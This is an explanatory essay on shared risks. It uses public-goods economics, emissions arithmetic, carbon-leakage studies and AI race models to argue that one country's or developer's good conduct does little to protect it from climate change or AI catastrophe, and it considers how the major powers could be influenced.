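# Why one actor's good conduct does not protect it from climate change and AI risk, and how it could influence the major powers

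## What makes a risk shared, and the argument in outline

Climate change and accidents with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in countries that did little to cause them. Suppose a country makes all its electricity from rivers and wind, and its law bars companies from releasing a powerful AI system until outside testers have tried to make it fail. Its summers still grow hotter, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and most of it came from power stations and cars abroad. If a developer on another continent loses control of an AI system that breaks into computer networks, the country's hospitals can go down along with everyone else's, since they run much the same software. One reason researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation is that no jurisdiction can keep the harm from AI inside its borders, according to *International Agreements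 on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals.

Even an accident that stays abroad can do harm at home. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a few high-profile incidents anywhere in the world can cause enough unease to keep everyone from benefiting from a technology. In an older and harsher example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the ships and weapons that Europeans developed devastated peoples in the Americas and Australia who had no part in inventing them.

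### Externalities, public goods and free riding

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on someone other than the actor that decides on the activity. An actor can be a country, a bloc such as the European Union, or a company. Soot from a factory is a local externality, and a government can tax it because the factory and its neighbours live under the same law. William Nordhaus (2018) explains in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Climate change*, that this remedy fails at world scale because current international law gives a majority of countries no means of making the rest share the burden.

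A public good is something nobody can be shut out of, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. A global public good, such as a stable climate, has both properties for all countries. A low risk of AI catastrophe also fits the definition, though the means of achieving it often do not. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out that a state can keep computing power, specialists and some safety techniques to itself, and may want to when a technique that makes a system safer also makes it more capable.

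Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, 2% of it to one country, and that country can avoid emitting the tonne for $30. The world would gain $70 overall, but the country would spend $30 to spare itself $2 of damage, whether or not other countries cut their emissions. If every country reasons this way, none makes the cut, even though each cut would prevent more damage than it costs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Barrett (1999) writes that when the game is played only once, the lack of a central authority is fatal to the collective good. Nordhaus similarly concludes that even the most democratic nation would do very little if it acted alone and in its own interest.

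AI developers face a similar calculation. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a company pays for its safety measures itself, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

Free riding between states explains only part of the inaction, at least on climate. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* traces much of it to fossil-fuel producers, on whom the costs of action fall most heavily, and who lobby against it or pass the costs on to consumers. A government that holds back for fear of acting alone may therefore move once it trusts the others, but that trust probably will not move one that holds back because of its coal industry.

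### How contributions combine

How much one actor's good conduct achieves depends on how individual efforts combine into a common level of protection. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared three rules for combining them. Suppose three countries make efforts of 5, 3 and 1, and the most careful then raises its effort from 5 to 8.

| Rule | Protection that everyone gets | Before | After |
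|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All efforts added together | 9 | 12 |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | 1 | 1 |
| Best shot | The largest effort | 5 | 8 |

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by what it takes to supply them. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of countries' efforts. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because one country that still harbours the virus can reinfect the rest. Defence against asteroids depends on the single best effort, because one state that deflects an asteroid protects everyone. Barrett added goods that countries supply by mutual restraint, such as not testing or using nuclear weapons. Restraint needs no common fund, but it is hard to enforce, since each country may see an advantage in being the exception. He also distinguished pure coordination, where countries only need to pick the same standard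 and then have little reason to depart from it.

Hirshleifer's main result is that people undersupply a weakest-link good less, and a best-shot good more, than a good that depends on the sum of contributions. Someone who shirks at the weakest link lowers his own protection, and nobody else can make up for it. Under the best-shot rule, each person has a reason to wait because an able neighbour may do the job. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people play such games and found that free riding followed the predicted order.

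That is good news for weakest-link risks only if every participant wants the good and has the means to provide it. Hirshleifer had in mind communities in a disaster, where each person's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Bostrom worries about people who don't share such a community's interest in survival. He expects that among billions of people there will always be a few who would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly.

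Barrett is more hopeful than Hirshleifer about single best efforts, but their views are compatible. A large state may gain more from asteroid defence than the whole system costs, and if so, it will pay alone if it must. Where no state gains that much, or where several could pay, states again have reason to wait for others. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) points out in *Book Review*, a review of Barrett's book, that leaders would still rather have another capable country bear the cost.

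### Where climate change and AI belong

Greenhouse gas emissions are the standard example of a risk that depends on the sum of everyone's actions. A tonne emitted anywhere has the same effect, and the absence of a very small emitter, such as Anomaly's examples of Monaco and Montenegro, hardly matters. But Barrett classes geoengineering, which would cool the earth by reflecting sunlight, as a single best effort because one state could do it alone. Nordhaus calls it dangerous and untested, and warns that it would not offset warming equally in all regions, so using it to help one country could harm another.

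Barrett (2013) shows how even emissions could change category. In its model, if everyone knows exactly how much warming would trigger a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, a treaty can easily keep countries below the threshold, because any country that broke the treaty would bring the disaster on itself as well. When the net benefit of avoiding the catastrophe is lower, treaties typically fail. The result depends on knowing the threshold with certainty, which real negotiators do not.

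Blomquist and colleagues place AI under three rules. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that software behaves as intended would be a best shot, because everyone could use it once it exists. Common standards for safety testing need the combined effort of many countries, or developers will move to wherever regulation is lightest. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link matter, because unsafe development in any one place could create risks for everyone. The research project AI Impacts (2016), in an essay that assumes governments will run AI development, assigns two further tasks to mutual restraint: not racing to be first, and not seizing the benefits for one country.

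The same essay classes alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, as a single best effort, like asteroid defence. If one state deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe from it. One effort can likewise be enough to discover an alignment method, but the method protects people only from the systems in which developers apply it, and a developer in a hurry may leave it out. The essay partly concedes this, since it expects a serious attempt at the problem only if no race is under way.

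Calling AI a weakest-link risk is also disputable. Most countries cannot build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, so their carelessness matters little for the gravest dangers. Blomquist and colleagues accept that most of the risks may come from a handful of countries even though the consequences reach everyone, and they fear that talk of a common task will let the leading developers off too lightly. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's weakest link as the extreme case of a wider class of "weaker link" goods. Frontier AI seems to belong to that class, because the least careful of the capable developers matters most but the others still count. It would come closer to the weakest-link extreme if dangerous systems became cheap enough for small groups to build.

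*Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) raises a different objection to comparing the two risks, based on how incentives change over time. It argues that damage from warming accumulates visibly until cooperation becomes each country's best choice, provided it trusts the others, whereas the reward for building artificial general intelligence first does not shrink with waiting. It allows that the reward would no longer attract those racing for it if they came to believe they would probably lose control of what they built. The disagreement is then partly about what developers and governments believe, which evidence can change.

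### The argument in premises

The case against relying on one's own good conduct runs as follows.

1. The harm that reaches an actor depends on what all actors do.
2. This actor's share of the harmful activity is small, or others would replace it.
3. Others will not change enough merely because this actor behaves well.
4. So the actor's own exposure to the harm hardly changes.

The reasoning is sound within the limits of each premise. Not all harm is shared. A country that closes its coal plants gets cleaner air whatever its neighbours do, and Blomquist and colleagues note that many immediate AI problems, such as unreliable infrastructure, appear locally first. Strict rules at home protect against these local harms, so the conclusion applies only to dangers that cross borders.

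The premise holds if an actor's contribution is either small or replaceable. Monaco's emissions are small. Bostrom illustrates replaceability with a thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The United States learns of it first, closes its physics departments and, improbably, keeps the secret. Scientists in other countries then discover it on their own. Although the United States is the largest scientific power in the world, stopping completely has only delayed the discovery. The premise can fail on both counts for a major power, meaning a state whose own conduct largely decides the size of the risk. In frontier AI, the United States and China fit that description, although each may see the other as its replacement.

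The claim that others will not follow is empirical and has to be tested against evidence. One reason to take it seriously is that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", according to Barrett in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, a report on a laboratory game about climate pledges. A country that cuts emissions first assures a hesitant neighbour only about its own conduct, not about that of the hundred or so other countries on which the neighbour also depends. Companies have trouble giving even that much assurance. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a developer that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep its safety standards unless somebody outside can enforce them. The word "merely" in the premise matters too, because besides behaving well, an actor can bargain, pay, attach conditions to trade or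 sell a better technology.

### A way to count the effect

For harms that add up, a simple identity keeps the parts of the argument separate:

**effect on the total = own restraint × (1 − leakage + induced change)**

Own restraint is the amount of harmful activity the actor gives up. Leakage is the share of that restraint that others cancel by doing more as a result, for example when a factory moves abroad. Induced change is the restraint that the actor's conduct causes in others, measured as a multiple of the actor's own restraint.

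If an actor that causes 2% of a harm stops entirely, with leakage of 15% (measured values for carbon vary) and no induced change, the total falls by 2% × (1 − 0.15) = 1.7%. For the total to halve, (1 − 0.15 + induced change) would have to equal 25, because 2% × 25 = 50%. Induced change would therefore have to be 24.15, or about 24 times the actor's own restraint. The rest of the world would have to give up nearly half of its own activity because of this one example. An actor with a 30% share and the same leakage would need induced change of only about 0.8.

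The identity is true by definition and explains nothing by itself. It measures activity rather than damage, and it does not suit weakest-link risks. Suppose nineteen AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, a twentieth has a 30% chance, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 42%. If the nineteen careful developers eliminate their own risk, the chance is still 30%, so which developer changes matters far more than the total amount of restraint.

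A 1.7% fall is too small to keep the actor safe, but it still prevents harm. If the harm would cost the world $10 trillion and damage is proportional to activity, the actor's restraint prevents $170 billion of damage. If the actor bears 2% of all damage, it saves $3.4 billion itself. If restraint costs $50 billion, the actor spends far more than it saves, but the world avoids more than three times that cost in damage. For climate, the benefit may well be larger, because Nordhaus expects damage to rise faster than temperature, so the last tonnes emitted do the most harm.

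## How much a country protects itself by cutting its own emissions

Warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so we can estimate how much warming a country prevents by multiplying the tonnes it avoids emitting by the warming per tonne. Every further 1,000 billion tonnes warms the earth's surface by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C, according to the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments.

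### The warming that one country avoids

Australia and South Africa each emit roughly 0.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, about 1% of the world total. If a country that size stopped overnight instead of continuing at the same rate, it would keep 0.4 × 25 = 10 billion tonnes out of the air over 25 years. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, the world would be 10 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 = 0.0045°C cooler. A strong El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific's surface, can raise the average global temperature by 0.1°C or more for a year, over twenty times as much.

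The largest emitters can do more. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency of an international team's latest annual count, projects that fossil fuels and cement will release 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026. China accounts for 32% of that, the United States for 13%, India for 8% and the European Union for 6%. The table applies the same arithmetic to three of them. Its last column uses CSIRO's estimate that the world can emit about 1,035 billion tonnes more and still have an even chance of staying below 2°C of warming. At the current 43.3 billion tonnes a year, which includes deforestation and other land-use changes, that allowance lasts about 24 years.

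| Who stops | Billion tonnes a year | Warming avoided after 25 years | Likely range | Extra time before the 2°C allowance runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country with 1% of emissions | 0.4 | 0.0045°C | 0.003–0.006°C | under 3 months |
| European Union | 2.3 | 0.026°C | 0.016–0.036°C | 1.3 years |
| United States | 5.0 | 0.056°C | 0.034–0.079°C | 3.1 years |
| China | 12.2 | 0.14°C | 0.08–0.19°C | 9.4 years |

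If every country stopped burning fossil fuels at once, the world would avoid about 0.43°C of warming over the same 25 years. China could therefore prevent about a third of this by itself, but it would still face the rest.

These figures assume that a country stops emitting overnight, which none can do. One that cuts its emissions in a straight line to zero over 25 years avoids half as much warming in that time, and one whose emissions were already falling avoids even less. Closing coal plants also removes sulphate particles that reflect sunlight, which offsets some of the benefit in the early years. On the other hand, the figures leave out methane and other greenhouse gases, and the benefit continues after 25 years because much of the carbon dioxide would have stayed in the air for centuries.

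Assuming constant emissions is reasonable for the world as a whole at present. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Fossil emissions may fall by 0.4% in 2026, though Carbon Brief gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Emissions in individual countries can change much more. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a rise of 4.4% in India, or about 0.13 billion tonnes. Three years of such growth would roughly equal the entire cut made by the country in the first row. India's growth is not leakage, however, because it would have happened without that cut.

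### Cheaper fuel for everyone else

A country that stops burning oil leaves more of it on the world market. The price falls, and drivers and factories elsewhere buy more. How much more depends on how strongly producers and the remaining buyers respond to the price. Economists express each response as an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. For a country that buys only a small part of the world's fuel, the leakage works out as

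**leakage = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)**

If a 1% drop in the oil price leads buyers in the rest of the world to use 0.3% more and producers to supply 1% less, leakage is 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%. For every 100 barrels the country gives up, producers leave 77 in the ground and other people burn 23. If producers cut supply by only 0.3%, others burn half of what the country saved. If producers sold the same amount at any price, others would burn all of it. The formula covers one fuel at a time, and the leakage in emissions is smaller if some of the extra oil or gas replaces coal.

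The same mechanism worked in reverse in 2026, when the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices rose. The Global Carbon Project projects a 1.9% fall in emissions from oil. But in India, where the government fixes the price of petrol and diesel, CSIRO notes that emissions from driving did not drop. By the same logic, drivers whose government fixes the pump price would not respond to cheaper oil either, so leakage would not occur in every market.

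### Industry that moves

Leakage also happens through trade in goods. If a cement maker pays for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits and its foreign competitor pays nothing, the competitor can undercut it. The cement maker may then lose orders or build its next plant abroad. If the foreign plants burn dirtier fuel, shifting production to them raises total emissions. The problem is most serious for steel, cement, aluminium and basic chemicals, which take a lot of energy to make and compete across borders. Home heating and most electricity generation cannot move abroad in this way.

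A border carbon charge, such as the one the EU now applies to some imports, can discourage factories from moving abroad but does little about cheap fuel, so it matters which of the two causes more leakage. *The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement* (Larch and Wanner, 2022) simulates what happens when a single country abandons its pledge under the 2015 agreement. It finds that a United States withdrawal would eliminate more than a third of the emission cuts that the world had promised. Most of the loss comes from the missing American cuts and the rest from leakage, mainly through lower world fuel prices.

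### Estimates of leakage

Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies that had modelled policies before they took effect. Leakage was typically 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, when the acting countries had no border charges. With border charges, it was typically −5% to 15%, with a mean of 6%. A negative value means that emissions in the rest of the world fell too, for instance because a charge reduced orders for goods from its dirtiest factories. With the other features of the models held constant, border charges lowered leakage by 6 percentage points. Leakage was also lower when the acting group was larger, since fewer countries remained outside it to increase their emissions.

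With 14% leakage, the United States would avoid 0.048°C of warming instead of 0.056°C, and the country with 1% of emissions would avoid 0.0039°C instead of 0.0045°C. Leakage therefore matters far less for the small country than the 99% of emissions that come from elsewhere.

Branger and Quirion's estimates all come from simulations, but researchers have since looked for leakage in actual trade and emissions records. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, studied the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets mainly for rich countries. They found that countries with targets imported about 8% more embodied carbon (the carbon emitted in making goods) from countries without them. China joined the World Trade Organization in the same period, so the targets may not explain all of the increase.

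Studies of the EU's carbon market have found less. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no sign in trade data that the market had pushed production abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, checked whether companies had moved emissions from their European sites to their sites elsewhere, and found no evidence that they had. In France, manufacturers in the scheme cut their emissions by 14% to 16% without producing less or buying more from unregulated suppliers, according to Colmer and colleagues in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*

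These results are reassuring about industry, with two reservations. For most of the years studied, the carbon price was low and the EU gave exposed industries many of their permits free, so a high price without free permits could have a larger effect. Comparing companies also cannot measure the effect of the fuel-price channel, because cheaper oil reaches companies inside and outside the scheme alike.

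### Cutting first and bargaining afterwards

One country's cut can also lead others to emit more, a risk the Norwegian economist Michael Hoel analysed in *Global Environmental Problems: The Effects of Unilateral Actions Taken by One Country* (1991). In his model, if countries never negotiate, the cut makes the damage a little less severe, so others have slightly less reason to cut and emit somewhat more, but never enough to cancel the whole cut. If the countries go on to negotiate, total emissions can end up *higher* than if no country had cut first.

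The terms a country can get in climate talks depend on what would happen if the talks failed. Once country A has promised to cut its emissions regardless of what others do, country B loses less if they fail, because it will benefit from A's cuts anyway. B can therefore hold out for an agreement that requires less of it.

If one country commits to a cut before negotiating, the total cut can end up slightly smaller, as a simple example shows. Suppose countries A and B value each avoided tonne equally, the cost of a further tonne rises in proportion to the amount already cut, and cutting is four times as expensive in A. Acting separately, A would cut 25 million tonnes and B 100 million. Now suppose they negotiate, neither can pay the other, and they choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over no deal, a standard rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed. They then agree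 to cut about 65 million and 163 million tonnes, or 228 million in total. If A first commits to cutting 50 million tonnes whatever happens, they agree on about 73 million and 152 million, or 225 million in total.

The loss is only about 1% here, and it depends on A being the country where cuts are expensive. If costs were equal, the same commitment would increase the total cut. If the two countries could pay each other, they would choose the total that was best for them jointly, and A's early promise would affect only who paid. Hoel therefore showed that acting first can backfire, not that it usually does. The countries in his model also know each other's costs, so B has nothing to learn from A's experience, whereas real governments often have a lot to learn about what cuts cost.

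A country that worries about losing leverage can make part of its emissions cuts depend on what other countries do. In 2007 the EU promised to cut emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020. It offered to cut them by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments, but kept its target at 20%.

### The owners of the fuel

In *Public Policies Against Global Warming* (2008), the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policies can raise emissions in the near term by changing when owners sell their oil, gas and coal. If governments announce policies that will grow stricter, an oilfield owner expects worse prices later and has a reason to sell more now. Sinn named this the "green paradox". A carbon tax causes it if the tax rises faster than the rate of interest, because waiting to sell then adds more to the owner's tax bill than he gains by paying later. The argument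 is strongest for oil that is cheap to extract, which owners will sell sooner or later at almost any price. It is weaker for coal that costs nearly as much to dig up as it sells for, since lower prices can keep that coal in the ground for good. *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) tested the idea on an American law against acid rain that Congress passed years before its limits took effect. Coal prices fell in the interval and power plants may have burned somewhat more coal, but they did not switch to the high-sulphur coal that the law would soon penalise.

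Bård Harstad's *Buy Coal!* (2012) proposes a way to prevent leakage through the fuel market. A group of countries that wants to limit warming would buy foreign deposits and leave them unmined. It should choose deposits that are barely worth mining, because their owners will sell them cheaply and because these are the ones that would otherwise be mined when the group cuts its own supply. In Harstad's model, the group can then extract less without foreign producers making up the difference, so leakage disappears. In practice, a later government can reopen a field that an earlier one sold, and owners can demand money for deposits that nobody would have mined. Each buyer also has an incentive to free-ride by letting the others pay. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní rainforest in the ground if the rest of the world paid it $3.6 billion, about half of the oil's estimated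 value. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and the president abandoned the plan.

### The case that large economies gain by acting alone

Avoiding even a few hundredths of a degree of warming may be worth a great deal of money. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay for Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) argue that the United States and the EU would each gain more than they spent by cutting most of their emissions, even if nobody else did anything.

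Bilal and Känzig focus on the domestic cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage that one more tonne of emissions does to a single country or bloc. They estimate it at $226 for the United States and $216 for the EU. A country or bloc acting only in its own interest would make every cut that costs less than this. Comparing these figures with estimates of what cuts cost, Bilal and Känzig conclude that both economies should eliminate over 80% of their emissions for their own sake. With conventional estimates of damage, the result is about a tenth as large.

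The difference comes from how they measure damage. Earlier researchers mostly compared warm and cool years within each country, after subtracting whatever all countries had in common in a given year, which removes the effect of a year that is warm everywhere. Bilal and Känzig instead track economic output in the years after unexpected changes in average global temperature. In the first version of a longer study, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), they estimated that 1°C of global warming lowers world output by 12%, and in a later version by over 20% in the long run. They attribute the large effect to extreme heat, wind and rain, which are closely linked to global temperature but only weakly to local averages. They then use a model of economic growth to convert the estimate into damage per tonne.

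If 1°C of warming costs 20% of output, the 0.056°C that the United States could avoid in 25 years would be worth about 1.1% of its output every year. If 1°C costs 2%, the benefit would be about 0.1%.

Other estimates of the same quantity are far lower. *Country-Level Social Cost of Carbon* (Ricke and colleagues, 2018) puts the damage to the United States at $48 a tonne, and the first Trump administration used figures below $10. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage to the entire world at about $190 a tonne, less than Bilal and Känzig attribute to the United States alone. Some of the gap comes from different choices about how much weight to give to people in the future, but much of it comes from different estimates of how warming affects output.

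There are good reasons to be careful with the high figures. They rely on a single global temperature record, and modern economic data cover only about sixty years of it. A few El Niños and volcanic eruptions account for much of the unexpected variation in temperature, and some of them happened close to oil shocks and recessions. With so few observations, statistical adjustment can only partly separate the effects of temperature from those of the economic shocks. A sudden warm year also differs from slow warming, which gives farmers time to change crops and cities time to prepare, so the figures may overstate the harm. They could also understate it, because decades of heat may do harm that a single year does not. Related research shows that such estimates can be fragile. In 2025 *Nature* retracted a prominent study of climate damage after critics found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan,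 had strongly affected its results. That study used regional temperatures, so its failure is not direct evidence against Bilal and Känzig.

But their conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. If the damage were half as large, the United States would still gain from every cut that costs less than $113 a tonne. Leakage of 14% would reduce the full $226 only to about $194. The claim that large economies have no selfish reason to act therefore looks weak, unless the true damage is close to the older estimates.

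Emissions cuts can pay for themselves without protecting the country that makes them. If the United States cut its emissions by 80%, it would avoid about 0.045°C of warming over 25 years and still suffer the warming caused by other countries. Even when cuts would benefit a country as a whole, its government may not make them, given the influence of fossil-fuel producers. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026.

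### What follows for small countries

The domestic cost of carbon is lower for smaller economies. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if damage is proportional to output, a country that produces 1% loses about $9 from each tonne emitted. If it considered only the damage to itself, it would make cuts that cost up to $9 a tonne. Even on Bilal and Känzig's high estimates, most countries still face the full free-rider problem.

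The EU's figure of $216 a tonne combines the damage to all 27 members. If each member decided alone and counted only its own damage, Germany, with roughly a quarter of the bloc's output, would put the damage from a tonne of emissions at about $50, and Malta at about 25 cents. When they decide together, all 27 can count the full $216.

Output is a poor guide to damage in hot, poor countries. Ricke and colleagues found that India bears the highest cost of any country, at $86 per tonne of carbon dioxide, although it emits only 8% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. Countries in that position have the most to gain from emissions cuts elsewhere, but many of them emit so little that they have almost nothing to offer in exchange.

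### What local action does protect against

Cleaner air is the largest immediate benefit of cutting emissions. Coal plants and diesel engines release fine particles that cause heart and lung disease in people who live nearby. In *How Much Carbon Pricing Is in Countries' Own Interests?*, Parry, Veung and Heine (2014) estimated what carbon price the twenty largest emitters should set if they ignored climate change and counted only local benefits, mainly better health. The average was $57.50 a tonne, though prices varied greatly between countries. That is over six times the $9 of climate damage per tonne that a country with 1% of world output would save itself. Not all of the health benefit is a reason to cut carbon, because a government can get some of it more cheaply by fitting filters to its coal plants, which does nothing for the climate.

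A country that uses less oil and gas is also less exposed when supplies fail, as they did when the Strait of Hormuz closed. Electric cars that run on domestic wind power cost no more to drive when tankers cannot leave the Persian Gulf.

A small country has to rely on adaptation to protect itself from the warming, with measures such as sea walls, drought-resistant crops, shaded streets, and warnings before storms and heatwaves. The free-rider problem is much milder for adaptation, because the people who pay for a sea wall are the ones who live behind it. In Bangladesh, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970. After the country built shelters and a warning system, Cyclone Sidr, a storm of at least comparable strength, killed about 3,400 in 2007. In the Indian city of Ahmedabad, a plan to warn residents and prepare hospitals for extreme heat prevented about 1,200 deaths a year, according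 to an evaluation by Hess and colleagues (2018).

A country cannot fully protect itself by spending more on adaptation. Sea walls do not stop the ocean from becoming more acidic, and a good harvest at home does not keep food cheap when crops fail in several exporting countries at once. People on low-lying atolls may have no higher ground to move to. Adaptation also costs more as temperatures rise, and how far they rise depends largely on other countries' emissions.

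## How much a country or company protects itself by being careful with AI

The danger from AI depends on how likely it is that any developer in the world will lose control of a dangerous system or let someone misuse it, whereas warming builds up with each tonne of greenhouse gas emitted. A country or company can protect itself from AI by lowering that likelihood or by limiting the damage it would suffer. Its options depend on whether it builds frontier AI.

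Most countries host no frontier developer, so banning reckless development there hardly changes the global danger. A country that hosts a developer can pass laws that make the company safer. The developer can also become safer without a law, but it risks losing customers, staff and investors to rivals that take less care.

### Five developers with a 10% risk each

Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one developer eliminates its 10% risk, the total falls by only 7 points, to 34%, because in some of the cases where it would have caused a catastrophe, another developer still does. If a new company then takes over the safe developer's customers and runs the same 10% risk, the total returns to 41%.

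| What changes | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 34% |
| One becomes perfectly safe and a new entrant takes its place | 41% |
| All five cut their risk by a fifth, to 8% | 34% |
| All five halve their risk, to 5% | 23% |
| Four of the five become perfectly safe | 10% |

For a country with no developer, the figure is 41% whatever it does at home. A country with one developer can lower it to 34%, and a country with four could lower it to 10% on its own, provided the work did not move abroad. The United States is much closer to the four-developer case than to the other two.

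The 10% is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the true figure. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, for two reasons.

Developers train similar systems with similar methods, so their systems may fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that today's safety methods are sound. Each developer's risk is 1% if the methods are sound and 19% if they are not, which still averages 10%. The combined danger is now 35%, and it falls to 30% if one developer becomes perfectly safe. In the extreme case where all five would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the combined danger would be only 10%, and making one developer perfectly safe would not reduce it.

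Developers also react to each other. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a feedback loop in which a company that expects a rival to release an unsafe system cuts corners to release its own first, perhaps believing that its system would be less dangerous. The rival then has more reason to hurry. If one developer's caution eased this pressure and the other four lowered their risk from 10% to 8% each, the overall risk would drop to 28%. If the other four instead saw a chance to overtake and their risk rose to just over 12% each, the overall risk would return to 41%.

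### How a race wears down precautions

Economists and philosophers have built models to work out which reaction is more likely. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its skill minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a precaution level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

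A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's hostility. Hostility ranges from 0, if the team does not mind who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team lowers its precautions until a further cut would cost it as much as it gains. The balance is easiest to work out when nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and µ, there are n teams, and each has hostility e and precaution level s. If one team lowers its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is that the team's AI becomes more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

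**precaution level = µ ÷ (e × n)**

up to a maximum of 1. Teams take fewer precautions when they are more hostile or more numerous, and more when skill counts for a lot compared with risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2. At that value, giving up all precautions helps a team as much as raising its skill by half the full range.

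| Teams | Hostility | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how skilled they are, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team can take precautions only up to its lead divided by its hostility. If it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it, so two closely matched teams take almost none. Adding teams usually increases the danger by making a close finish more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a larger field is then likely to be skilled enough to win while being careful.

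Under the same rules, a leader can reduce the danger by being too careful to win. Suppose two fully hostile teams have skills of 1 and 0.7, and both know it. The leader can still win with a precaution level of 0.3, so the danger is 70%. If the leader visibly commits to complete precautions, its score falls to 0, and the rival can win with a precaution level of almost 0.7, which lowers the danger to about 30%. A fully hostile leader would still refuse to make this commitment, because it considers defeat as bad as disaster, but one that feared disaster more than defeat might make it.

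With five such teams, the leader's sacrifice achieves much less, because the second team takes over the lead and has to stay ahead of the third. If skills are spread evenly, its lead is on average as large as the first team's was, so the average danger does not change.

### Luck, and watching the rival

In that model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. Cutting precautions then gives a less certain advantage, and the race usually becomes safer. They also found that knowing a rival's skill is more dangerous than not knowing it, as in the earlier model, only if small leads come close to deciding the race. In the example they plot, the threshold is the point where giving up a tenth of full precautions raises a team's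 chance of winning an even race from 50% to about 65%. If luck matters more than that, it is safer for rivals to know each other's abilities, since many will discover that they are too far apart for cutting precautions to be worthwhile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal to discourage the United States, which responded by building faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

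Their other change, which makes the outlook worse, is to count the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Real developers run risky systems long before anyone has won, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Each side is still slowed by all of its own precautions, but the common safety now depends only partly on them. If the sides are fully hostile, do not know how strong they are and affect safety equally, each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered.

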